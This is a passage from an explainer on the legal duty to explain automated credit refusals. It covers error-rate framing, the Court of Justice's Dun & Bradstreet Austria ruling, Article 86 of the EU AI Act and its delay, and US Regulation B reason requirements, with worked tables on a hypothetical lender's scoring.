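A statement of scope can be very short. Adding "outside region 7" to (B), "Everyone who scores 30 gets a loan", makes it true. When there are too many exceptions to list, the lender can state in the letter how often the explanation fails, but that figure depends heavily on which people the lender counts.

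Suppose again that 100 of every 1,000 applicants live in region 7 and that (B) wrongly predicts a loan for 30 of them. If 30% of applicants in every region score below 30, the lender refuses 330 people in all.

| Who is counted | People | (B) is wrong about | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Refused applicants | 330 | 30 | 9% |
| Refused applicants in region 7 | 60 | 30 | 50% |

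Only refused applicants receive the letter, so "correct for 97% of applicants" would be true but would understate their risk by a factor of three, and by a factor of about seventeen for those in region 7.

General warnings seem to achieve little. The one the law students read before judging the bail model didn't appear to help. A warning such as "this explanation may be incomplete" applies to almost every explanation, so it gives readers no reason to doubt a particular one. With a specific warning, such as "this letter doesn't cover how we set regional thresholds", they at least know what to ask about. Percentages are also risky, because if unlabelled numbers made a robot seem intelligent, a precise error rate might make a poor explanation seem scientific.

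### Having someone else read the full account

A minister who can't assess an epidemic model relies on a scientific adviser to read the technical work and vouch for a summary. Something similar happened in the Vienna dispute over a mobile phone contract that led to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading European case on automated explanations.

A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information that suggested her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court couldn't determine for itself what a proper explanation would require, so it appointed an expert. The expert wanted the firm to disclose

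- the personal data it had used,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value it had given her for each factor, and
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her check all this, the expert also asked for scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

Few customers could use such a list without help, which is the argument for an intermediary. The intermediary can read the formula and the comparison scores, then tell the customer in a sentence whether the firm's account is correct. But this process takes money and time. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm had broken the law, and the customer was still trying to have that decision enforced when the European judgment came in February 2025.

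The customer also has to judge the intermediary, which is easier than judging a model because she can ask who is paying, what the expert was allowed to see and whether other experts agree. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all use the same method. If two experts each independently miss a fault 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if both measure only fidelity, both will approve the claim that "customers of our Riverside branch need a score of 40", because it predicts every real decision.

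### What the European judgment requires

The customer had relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Vienna court asked whether this required an exhaustive explanation. The Court of Justice held that it gives people a genuine right to an explanation, which must be concise and intelligible.

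Giving people a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. But a company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation.

The explanation must also describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their personal data the company used. The Court added that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable result it had communicated and the actual profile that led to the refusal. A simple account in which all factors had equal weight would not be enough if the firm had calculated the score another way. In effect, the Court required the explanation to be both comprehensible and faithful.

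For credit profiles, the Court suggested a way to make an explanation both accurate and easy to understand. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in the data used would have led to a different result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* calls this a pragmatic-sounding method. It also suits refused applicants, who need to know which factors made the difference.

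Of the lender's four explanations, (B) and (D) would fail because they state a rule or reason the lender didn't apply. (A) is true, but it would probably fail too, because it doesn't tell applicants that the lender used their address. (C), "Anyone earning at least 70, with debt of at most 50 and no missed payments, gets a loan", omits this too. A letter that gives the score, the two thresholds and the changes that would have led to approval would have a good chance of passing.

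If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court thus acts as the expert intermediary, with access that no customer could obtain alone.

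### Article 86 and its delay

The GDPR right discussed in the Vienna case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, which can include decisions by a human official. If such a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can request "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* on the European Commission's website. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

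Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application, and was not among the provisions that the EU postponed that summer. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a federation of the leasing industry, notes that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. A refused borrower will therefore probably have little use for Article 86 before December 2027.

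Some borrowers may have to wait much longer. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps its old model unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, argues that the Vienna judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86 because both concern a right to a meaningful explanation. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. It also wants explanations to contain enough for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to a regulator. Its examples of breaches include biased data, poor validation and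 a lack of human oversight.

That last demand is hard to meet in a letter to a layperson. An applicant can understand "region 7 requires 40", but checking whether the lender validated the regional threshold properly takes records and statistical skill. The lender could state in the letter who validated the model and where to complain, and leave the inspection to the regulator.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

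The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have for decades required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The reasons must be specific, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Shanklin and colleagues still described the duty as binding in 2026. A change in an agency's informal guidance would not remove the duty, because it rests on a statute and a regulation.

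The official commentary on Regulation B allows short explanations. It doesn't require a set number of reasons, and states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. But lenders must disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, so (D) would be unlawful however sensible it sounded.

The commentary allows several methods of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely qualified. The table uses invented averages for that group. In it, the lender deducts 10 points for region 7 and requires a total of 30.

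| Factor | This applicant | People who just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +50 | +46 | +4 |
| Debt | −15 | −14 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Region | −10 | −1 | −9 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The region is the main reason by this method, and debt is a distant second. Income isn't a reason, because the applicant earns more than most people who just qualified. Yet an income of 55 would have secured the loan, so the what-if method would list income. Both answers are true, because the American one shows where the applicant compares badly with successful borrowers and the European one shows what could have changed the result.

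An American notice can also be true without being much use. The lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it counted against the applicant. This applicant would learn from a notice reading "place of residence; debt" that their address mattered, but not how much debt to pay off.

### Do these rules ask for the impossible?

None of these rules requires an explanation to match the model on every possible input, although Rao's trilemma for regulators assumes that it must. The Court of Justice rejected an exhaustive account, Article 86 requires the "main elements", and Regulation B requires the principal reasons. All three concern a decision about one person, which can have a short, true explanation even if the whole model is too complex to describe.

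The European requirement is more demanding where it refers to "principles". A highly irregular model may have no principles that anyone could state briefly and truthfully, although its owner could still list changes that would have reversed the decision.

A court might decide that such a list doesn't explain the procedure. The owner would then have to use a more regular model. This would restrict lenders, but they could comply, because readable models often predict almost as well on data in tables.

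Enforcement is a more serious problem. The customer in Vienna had reason to suspect something was wrong, because the firm's favourable account didn't fit the refusal, but an applicant who receives (D) has no such clue, because the invented reason fits the decision and sounds sensible.

An authority with access to the model could check a sample of letters by changing each factor that a letter names and seeing whether the decision changes. (D) fails this check and (A) passes. The authority could then change the factors that the letter doesn't name. (A) would fail this second check, because changing the address changes the decision. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, both checks take a total of 300 runs of the model per letter, which a computer can usually do in seconds.
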